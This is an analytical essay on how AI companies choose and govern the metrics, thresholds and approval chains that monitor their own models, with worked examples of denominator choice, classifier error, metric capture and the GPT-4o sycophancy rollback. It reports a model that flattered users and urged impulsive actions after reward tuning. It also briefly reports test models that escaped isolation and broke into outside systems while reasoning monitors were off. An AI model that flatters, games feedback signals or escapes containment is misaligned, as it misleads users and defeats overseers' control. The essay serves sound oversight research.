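# Conflicts of interest when product teams define the metrics that monitor their own AI

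## What a monitoring metric is made of and where interests enter it

Companies keep measuring their public AI products after launch. They count how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice or a filter blocks a harmless request. A monitoring metric is a number like these, computed regularly from a system's behaviour and used to judge whether the system is safe or working as intended. Many metrics have a threshold, a value that requires a response such as an alert, an account ban or a delayed launch.

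Outside standards settle little of what goes into a monitoring metric. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in use, with more than 250 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often found it unclear what to monitor and how, lacked standards to monitor against, and had not settled who should do the monitoring. In practice the company decides, and much of the work falls to the product team, which builds, launches and grows the product and whose success depends on its use or revenue. The team therefore chooses how to compute a metric while standing to lose if the result is bad.

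### The decisions behind one number

A rate of harmful replies involves at least eight decisions, though it looks like a plain observation: which harm counts, which conversations to sample, what to divide the count by, who or what labels the cases, where to set the threshold, what happens when the rate crosses it, who sees the result, and who may change any of these.

A hypothetical chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and sends an average of 20 replies in each, or 200 million replies in total. Nine million of the conversations are short and 1 million are long. Exactly one harmful reply occurs in 0.01% of the short conversations (900) and 0.2% of the long ones (2,000), for a total of 2,900 harmful replies a day. The company can report this in four ways.

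| What the figure covers | Harmful replies | Divided by | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations only | 2,000 | 1 million conversations | 0.2% |
| All conversations | 2,900 | 10 million conversations | 0.029% |
| Short conversations only | 900 | 9 million conversations | 0.01% |
| Single replies | 2,900 | 200 million replies | 0.00145% |

All four figures are true, although the highest is about 138 times the lowest. If the company had promised to delay its next version when the rate exceeds 0.02%, the first two figures would require a delay and the other two would not.

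Growth can also improve the overall rate without making anyone safer. If a marketing campaign adds 5 million short conversations a day, with the same 0.01% rate, harmful replies rise from 2,900 to 3,400 a day. But the rate over all conversations falls from 0.029% to about 0.023%, because the new traffic is mostly harmless small talk.

The same effect appears in real figures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. OpenAI published both measures, so readers can see the gap. If a company published only the share of messages, its figures would be accurate, but the problem would look five to seven times smaller.

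The split between long and short conversations also reflects a real difference. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can degrade in long ones. ChatGPT might point a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

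The choice of sample can matter as much as the denominator. Anthropic tested how its Claude Opus 4.5 model and the older Opus 4.1 handle conversations about suicide and self-harm. On single messages with a clear risk, the newer model responded appropriately 98.6% of the time and the older one 97.2%. In conversations of several turns, the scores were 86% and 56%. In a third test, the models continued real conversations that users had shared with Anthropic, some of which earlier models had handled badly, and scored 91% and 36%. The three tests use different scenarios, so conversation length alone does not explain the differences between them. But a reader who saw only the single-message test would conclude that the older model was nearly as good as the newer one.

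Someone first has to decide which harms to count. OpenAI's standard safety tests for new models had long covered suicide and self-harm. In October 2025 the company announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide, both of which it had looked at before but not as part of the standard set. Even a harm that is included may be measured only through a proxy. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for judging AI systems against ethical principles. Most of the measures looked at the model or its output, and the review found no case in which anyone had traced such a measurement to a harm that users experienced. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) warns against a related mistake, confusing a criterion (the quality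 one cares about) with the metric that stands in for it. People who confuse the two cannot ask whether the metric suits its purpose.

Labelling brings in more judgement. Nobody can read 200 million replies a day, so companies rely on classifiers, AI models that sort text into categories, and check part of the results by hand. Experts also disagree about labels. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. When the harm is rare, even a low error rate can badly distort the count. Suppose the invented chatbot's classifier catches 90% of the 2,900 harmful conversations and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It would correctly flag about 2,600 conversations and wrongly flag about 10,000 (false positives). The flagged share would be 0.13%, more than four times the true rate. A stricter setting might catch only 60%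 of the harmful conversations and wrongly flag one harmless conversation in ten thousand. The flagged share would drop to 0.027%, close to the true rate by coincidence, but the classifier would miss 1,160 harmful conversations (false negatives).

There are two thresholds: the score at which the classifier flags a conversation and the overall rate at which the company acts. The right place for the first depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Published research gives a team little help with either threshold. Of the 791 measures that Rismani and colleagues collected, only 213 came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those came with any discussion of a suitable threshold. Leading AI companies have published thresholds for the level of dangerous ability at which they will add safeguards, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes these thresholds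 as ad hoc and thinly justified.

The response to an alarm is a separate choice. In August 2025 OpenAI sent conversations in which users seemed to plan violence against others to human reviewers, who could ban the account and might refer an imminent threat to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. A product team can keep a strict threshold but soften the response, so that crossing the threshold now leads to a meeting instead of a delay. The team can also keep the result to itself. Rao and colleagues record complaints from participants in the NIST workshops that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary.

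Finally, a team can revise its definitions. OpenAI candidly warned that its definitions and tools evolve and that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. There are good reasons to revise a crude definition. But if the invented company adopts a new definition that excludes a quarter of its 2,900 cases, its chart shows the same fall as if it had prevented those cases, and someone who sees only the chart cannot tell which happened.

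### Conflict of interest, metric capture and Goodhart's law

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary one. A conflict in this sense is not itself wrongdoing, although the term often sounds like an accusation in ordinary speech. For a doctor, the primary interest is the patient's welfare. For someone who monitors an AI product, it is an accurate account of whether the product harms people, and the secondary interests are the launch date, the growth target and the promotion that may depend on them. Most secondary interests are legitimate.

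On this definition, a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone, so identifying one is a judgement about the situation and not about the person's character. The National Academies give two reasons for not examining motives case by case. The first is that outsiders can rarely establish them, because professional work consists of many small judgements that nobody has time to review, and trying to would be intrusive. The second is that people may not know an interest is influencing them. OpenAI may well have been sincere when it wrote that its goal was not to hold people's attention, but sincerity does not remove a conflict of this kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies the idea to the leading AI developers, which compete on capability and speed while deciding when their own systems are too risky to release, and whose safety teams can come under pressure to narrow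 the scope of a test or sign off early.

Motives are especially hard to judge here because the same choice can serve both the users and the product team. False alarms hurt users as well as usage figures. For example, a novelist writing a sad chapter could fairly complain about repeated crisis-line banners. A team that raises the classifier's threshold may want to help the novelist, meet its growth target, or both, and the new setting looks the same in each case.

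Metric capture occurs when a metric's definition, threshold or reporting comes to serve the people the metric is meant to check. It can happen without anyone lying or planning it. Suppose the invented team finds that its classifier labels long conversations poorly, and drops them from the metric until the labels improve. The reason is legitimate, but the reported rate falls from 0.029% to 0.01%, and 2,000 of the 2,900 daily harms are no longer counted. If the labels never become good enough because nobody on the team gains from improving them, the metric has been captured.

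Capture differs from Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the law to a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, which Keith Hoskin later reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularised. Under Goodhart's law, the measure can stay the same while behaviour changes to satisfy it. If the invented team trained its chatbot to avoid the phrases that the classifier catches, and the chatbot gave the same bad advice in other words, the rate would fall without any reduction in harm. With capture, the measure itself changes, and the chatbot's behaviour may stay the same.

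The law also does not always hold. The same paper cites mathematical work in which this depends on how often extreme values occur in the true goal compared with the gap between goal and measure. Roughly, pushing for the highest scores mostly selects for error if extreme values are more common in the gap than in the goal, but a high score can remain good evidence of progress toward the goal if they are more common in the goal.

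The invented team would be falsifying data if it reported 900 harmful replies in all conversations when its records contained 2,900. An investigator with access to the records could catch that, whereas under capture the records and the report agree. Gaming a test is another kind of deception. Volkswagen's engineers, in an example from *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* in Issues in Science and Technology, wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and changed how the company's diesel cars ran during it. Volkswagen did not control that test, and a company that writes its own test has less need to game it.

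The distinction affects which remedies are suitable. The natural response to Goodhart's law is to replace measures before they become unreliable, and the essay in Issues in Science and Technology recommends that every major evaluation framework carry an expiry date. But frequent revision gives a team with a stake in the results more chances to choose a convenient definition. The essay combines expiry dates with independent reviews and several evaluators whose incentives differ. Without safeguards like these, revising metrics to counter Goodhart's law would worsen the conflict of interest.

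Separation of duties is an older safeguard against a single interested party. It prevents any one person or team from controlling every step of a process that could be abused. NIST's *Separation of Duty (SOD)*, a glossary entry on computer security, gives the example of payroll, where whoever authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. An organisation can fix the roles in advance or use a two-person rule, under which any authorised person may take the first step but someone else must take the second. For a metric, the product team might propose a new denominator, and someone outside the team would have to approve it. Dividing all eight decisions is harder, because the people best placed to make them often have the conflict.

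### Why builders usually write the metrics

Product teams hold the data. Chat logs contain personal information that a company often cannot lawfully share without consent, and contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing. Less access can mean worse findings. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

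Builders also know where a system tends to break. An outsider might not think to test the two-hundredth message of a conversation separately from the second. Metrics depend heavily on how the product is used, so a rule that suits a tutoring app may be useless for a coding assistant.

False alarms also create work for reviewers. In the example above, the looser classifier flagged about 12,600 conversations a day. If each takes five minutes to review, that is 1,050 hours of work a day, or about 130 people on eight-hour shifts, most of them reading harmless chats. An outside body that didn't have to do or fund this work could keep asking for a more sensitive detector. The product team has to keep the system workable, and it hears from annoyed users. It hears much less about the 290 harmful conversations a day that even this classifier misses. The harm from those falls first on users and their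 families, and may reach the company late or not at all. The team's experience with false alarms therefore helps it judge where to set thresholds, but also biases that judgement.

Anthropic published results from a test of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. It gave its models older conversations to continue and checked whether they corrected course where needed. Opus 4.5 did so appropriately 10% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. Anthropic conceded that there was much room for improvement. It also explained that it had trained Haiku to push back more, that users can find this excessive, and that it had reduced the tendency in Opus, which did very well on another sycophancy test. The explanation is plausible, and hardly anyone outside the company could have supplied it. But it attributes part of a poor safety score to a choice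 about how pleasant the product should be, and outsiders have little besides the company's word for how much of the score that choice explains.

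## Who sets safety metrics and thresholds inside AI companies

When outsiders cannot check a company's safety score, it matters who inside the company is responsible for it. The largest AI developers have safety frameworks for possible catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. These frameworks set out which dangerous abilities the developers test for, which safeguards they will add and who decides. The developers publish far less about who decides on everyday harms, such as bad advice about suicide, emotional dependence, fraud or errors.

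### Who writes the capability thresholds

Most safety frameworks call for safeguards, or a halt, when a model reaches a capability threshold, a set level of dangerous ability. Each company writes its own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks and finds such thresholds in nine, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, first proposed policies of this kind in 2023.

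Companies have considerable freedom in how they define thresholds, including the baseline they use for comparison. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with that in a world without generative AI. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the company's threat scenarios. If rival models already offer the same help, a new model may not uniquely enable anything, so it could cross OpenAI's threshold but stay below Meta's.

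OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and announce the change, which is the only one of these conditions that outsiders can easily check.

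xAI relies more than most companies on benchmark scores, as METR notes, and describes thresholds and metrics that it "may utilize". A benchmark score is easier to check than an overall judgement, but xAI still picks the benchmark and the passing mark. All five companies include some provision for accountability and for updating the policy. Google DeepMind and Meta also set conditions for halting development and say how often they will test, while METR lists xAI under neither heading. A tally like this shows that a provision exists, and not how much power it gives anyone.

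### From test results to a launch decision

Before OpenAI launches a model, its staff run automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff from different parts of the company. The group considers the scores but is not bound by them. It can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper study, for example by outside experts. If it concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, it reviews a second report on the safeguards and recommends a launch, more testing or stronger protection.

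OpenAI's "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, makes the final decision and decides whether to accept any remaining risk.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment should go ahead. Afterwards, they send the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of Anthropic's directors.

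| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Setting capability thresholds | Staff draft; Safety Advisory Group approves the underlying threat models | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves |
| Testing and drafting | Staff | Internal experts |
| Advice before the decision | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers, usually some outsiders |
| Launch | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
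| Check from above | Board can reverse; its safety committee can halt a release | Board and Trust must approve in one special case |
| Amending the framework | Chief executive or designee, advised by Safety Advisory Group | Board, after consulting the Trust |

Neither chain ends with a product team, but both run through the chief executive, who is responsible for the company's growth as well as its safety. One argument for this arrangement is that somebody has to weigh a risk against a product's benefits, and a safety group that never had to consider the downsides of delay might refuse everything. But the conflict of interest is greater when the same person also has a say in judging how large the risk is.

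OpenAI formally separates judging risk from deciding what to do about it, giving the first task to an advisory group and the second to Leadership. Leadership weakens that separation because it appoints the group's members and chair and can renew members' one-year terms, so a member who wants to stay has a reason to avoid unwelcome advice. OpenAI also asks the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which means the group has to consider disruption to the business when it gives advice.

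Leadership can also act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". This rule sensibly prevents the group from blocking a launch by never finishing its review. But it has no exception for reviews that are heading towards an unfavourable recommendation, so Leadership could launch before the recommendation arrives.

Anthropic requires both its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer to approve launches. The value of the officer's approval depends on whether the officer can refuse the chief executive. Anthropic describes the officer as a designated member of staff and lists no fixed term or protection from dismissal among its governance measures. The officer also holds many of the duties that a stricter system would divide: proposing changes to the policy, approving launches, overseeing the policy's implementation, receiving reports of violations and interpreting unclear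 wording.

Some of Anthropic's other rules offset this. A complaint about the officer can go to a board member, and at least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions. Roughly once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the decisions were right.

The special case in the table concerns marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, lists among Anthropic's additional commitments that the board and the Trust must approve a decision to go ahead when this argument plays "a major role" in it. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so may be the first to decide whether that approval is needed. The board and the Trust see the report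 later and could object, but the model may already be in use by then.

### What the boards can do

OpenAI's board gained a stronger formal role when the company restructured in October 2025. A nonprofit now controls a for-profit corporation, and the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety in both. OpenAI agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. This is an important check on metric capture, because meeting a lenient threshold doesn't guarantee release. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

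The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee in 2024. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), Kolter said that the committee could request delays until the company had put certain safeguards in place, but would not say whether it had ever done so. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, quotes his testimony in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Its requests for more data had also delayed other models, and Kolter reported no pushback. The committee evidently can delay models, but the public still has no details of why it did so.

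The same campaign doubts that the committee can keep up with the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have their own staff, though OpenAI may employ such people without announcing it. The overlap between the boards is better documented. As of September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's. OpenAI had agreed to name a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring, but had not yet done so. Two newly appointed directors run companies that are OpenAI customers. A customer may want better and cheaper models soon, which is a weaker secondary interest than a shareholder's.

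Anthropic's board is less involved in individual launches. It receives the Risk Reports, quarterly updates on reported violations, and prompt notice of any confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

### Who may change the rules

A company that cannot meet a threshold might change it, so the power to amend a framework matters as much as the power to apply it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations to Leadership, which decides, as it does for launches. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes, but the board must approve them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new version, with a log of the differences, by the day it takes effect.

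Anthropic's process is stricter, but the company still issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Its log (Anthropic, 2026) shows that the changes varied widely. One redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, another clarified what "doubling the rate of progress" means, and the April version that strengthened the Trust also gave it a veto over the choice of outside reviewers. Frequent amendment is therefore weak evidence of capture, and a reader has to look at what each change did and who gained from it.

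Failing to amend a framework can matter too. In its framework, dated April 2025, OpenAI promises a review at least once a year. OpenAI also says it expects to update the framework before any model reaches "Critical", the higher of its two thresholds, because the framework does not yet specify the safeguards for that level in detail. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity and that the company would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation on September 1. At the time of the campaign's review that month, OpenAI had not published the revision.

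In the meantime, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and tightened the isolation of its test systems. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising these measures when it needed them. The objection is fair even if the measures were good, because a standard written after the result is known can always be made to fit it. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any major training run of this kind continues, and said a framework to codify this was in preparation.

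A company can change how its safety framework works without amending the text, by changing the staff who carry it out. OpenAI's framework makes Leadership responsible for resourcing the work, so Leadership can shrink, split or enlarge the group that does the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The Safety and Security Committee has more protection, since OpenAI must give the Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

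### Everyday product monitoring

These chains of approval cover few of the harms that users encounter. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI's framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Emotional dependence that builds over months would probably not meet the last condition.

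Persuasion failed the test, so OpenAI removed it from the framework's tracked categories in April 2025. OpenAI now handles it through rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political use and investigations of misuse. As a result, the framework no longer requires the Safety Advisory Group to review a model's persuasive ability before launch.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. It sets three risk levels each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, and describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand. That is plausible, since an influence campaign becomes visible only when the model is in use. But this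 approach relies more on everyday monitoring, for which the framework sets no threshold.

The same document's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, no single incident would come near 50 deaths.

In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said that its platform safety teams do the everyday work of defining usage policies, monitoring use and model behaviour, taking enforcement action and passing what they learn to the teams that work on earlier stages of safety. Their name suggests that these are not product teams. If one team did all of this, it would write the rules, count the violations and decide what to do about them, but OpenAI refers to teams in the plural, so it may divide the tasks.

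The authority of OpenAI's board committee might also extend to safety metrics and thresholds, since it covers safety practices in model deployment. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell whether a new threshold for flagging self-harm would need the committee's approval or only a decision by the team that runs the classifier.

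OpenAI has been more specific about alarms in its own research systems since it handled one badly. In July 2026 the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the campaign's account, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI was not running its monitors of model reasoning on the tests involved.

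In August OpenAI described a new rule for responding to alerts from its monitoring system. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it immediately alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is a false positive. A research team that wants its run to continue therefore has to help show that the alarm is wrong. The system looks for models that steal data or defeat safeguards, but not for users in distress.

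Ordinary firms that deploy AI also have to decide who is responsible for what. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for assessing this. A matrix assigns each group, from leaders and developers to users and affected communities, a level of responsibility at each stage from the first idea to monitoring. Assessors then use interviews to check whether people met their responsibilities. The researchers tried the method on a document-tagging tool in a large private company and a tool for allocating housing assistance in a public agency, and also interviewed six experts.

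The researchers found early signs that the method is usable and reveals problems specific to each system. With only two cases, the study cannot show how often product teams in such firms set their own metrics, nor was it designed to. It does offer a practical test, which is to ask each person separately what they are responsible for and see whether anyone claims responsibility for the threshold. Kim and colleagues define a "third party" as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Another department of the same company could meet that definition, although it would share the company's interest in a good result.

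### What the law leaves to the company

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the law does not set the thresholds. The law also requires internal governance practices to ensure the developer carries out the framework, but it does not specify who must approve a launch. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires a published framework and leaves the thresholds to the developer.

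Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, summed up the duty California law places on AI developers to Fortune (2026) as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". He accused OpenAI of failing to meet even that standard when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denies. His summary describes the structure of the law well. A developer may change its plan but must not break or misrepresent the current one, and violations can bring substantial penalties.

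Penalties for broken promises can also encourage a company to promise less. OpenAI now has two frameworks, and it offers the newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its compliance document under SB 53. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the *Preparedness Framework*, noting that it does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, though the group can still make recommendations and propose amendments. OpenAI says the older framework covers practices beyond what the law requires. These accounts can both be true. The arrangement matters for conflicts of interest because the more detailed division of duties is in the document with less legal force.

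The newer framework also has its own amendment process, run by OpenAI's legal department. Executive leadership and the heads of safety, security, legal and compliance may propose changes. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", a looser term than approval. OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders can then compare versions, though they may see the new one only after it has taken effect.

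The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Signatories must also assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is sound, but they choose who fills these roles.

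OpenAI says in its published answer that OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for EU compliance, with oversight by that company's board. For detail on launch decisions, OpenAI refers readers to its *Preparedness Framework*, which gives roles in those decisions to the chief executive and the advisory group that the chief executive or a designee appoints.

European law covers everyday monitoring separately, and only for some products. Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider writes its own monitoring plan, which must be proportionate to the risks. The EU has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A general chatbot usually falls outside the high-risk class,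 so Article 72 would not govern whether its maker counts harmful replies by message or by conversation, or who makes that choice.

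## Choosing what to measure

A company that chooses its own measures can leave a harm unmeasured. OpenAI left sycophancy unmeasured in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

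### How OpenAI built and reviewed the update

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

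The update then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness, on prepared test sets | Generally good |
| Expert "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked with it | Some testers found it slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
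| Small A/B tests | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users liked it |

OpenAI's safety checks included blocking evaluations, which are tests whose failure stops a launch, but these dealt mainly with people trying to misuse the model. An ordinary user who receives too much praise is not misusing it. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, mostly to track progress. Its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but OpenAI had no launch test for it.

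The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting flattery because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up data and then counted thumbs-up as a sign of success. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model scores better in both training and the test, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

### The decision to launch

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company narrowed many candidate versions to a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, then compared them in an A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

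OpenAI released HH even though the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check and disliked the model. A member of the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI's account largely agrees. The company considered withholding an update with good test results because of a few testers' subjective impressions. It launched the update because users had responded well, and has since called that the wrong decision. The accounts differ on what the testers said. According to OpenAI, hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

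The order of the checks also mattered, because safety tests determined which versions were eligible and popularity then helped pick the winner among them. A harm with no test could not disqualify a version, and if users enjoyed the harmful behaviour, the A/B test would favour it. This process could therefore select a sycophantic chatbot without anyone intending it. The Model Behavior team was the only check in a position to notice, and it had no metric to support its objection.

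### The return to an earlier version

Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring a version from late March called GG.

GG was sycophantic as well. Altman had posted that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to roll back further because it would lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Those gains also benefited users. But OpenAI had scores for maths and coding and no launch test for flattery, so it could measure only one side of the trade-off. It adjusted GG's system prompt to limit the flattery, though it later acknowledged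 that such adjustments do less than retraining. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

OpenAI could not tell how many people the flattery affected. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases are examples of the kind of harm OpenAI was not counting, though they don't establish how often ChatGPT caused or worsened a crisis.

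### Return rates as a measure of success

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial among colleagues who judged their work by how impressive the research was. By April 2025 the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team.

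OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it says it cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

A return rate is a better measure than time spent, since it does not reward the product for prolonging conversations. But it treats someone who comes back every day for help with spreadsheets the same as someone who comes back every day because they have stopped seeing friends. OpenAI had some evidence that this difference mattered. Its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and run a month-long study of 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people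 may use it more, so the finding does not prove that heavy use does harm, but it does mean that frequent use alone is weak evidence of benefit.

The safety researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team for this, and some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI dropped the idea, then introduced the reminders months later, in August 2025, after reports of severe effects on some users. The doubts about the study may have been sound, but the researchers still had to persuade a team whose success depended on usage to adopt a feature that might reduce it.

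Pressure for growth continued after OpenAI made its models safer. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to staff, which four employees described to the Times. He said that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

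### Counting users in distress

That same month, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of distress. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, the 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania came to about 560,000 people, and the 0.15% with heightened emotional attachment to about 1.2 million. The share whose conversations included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent was also 0.15%, or about 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so the figures cannot be added together.

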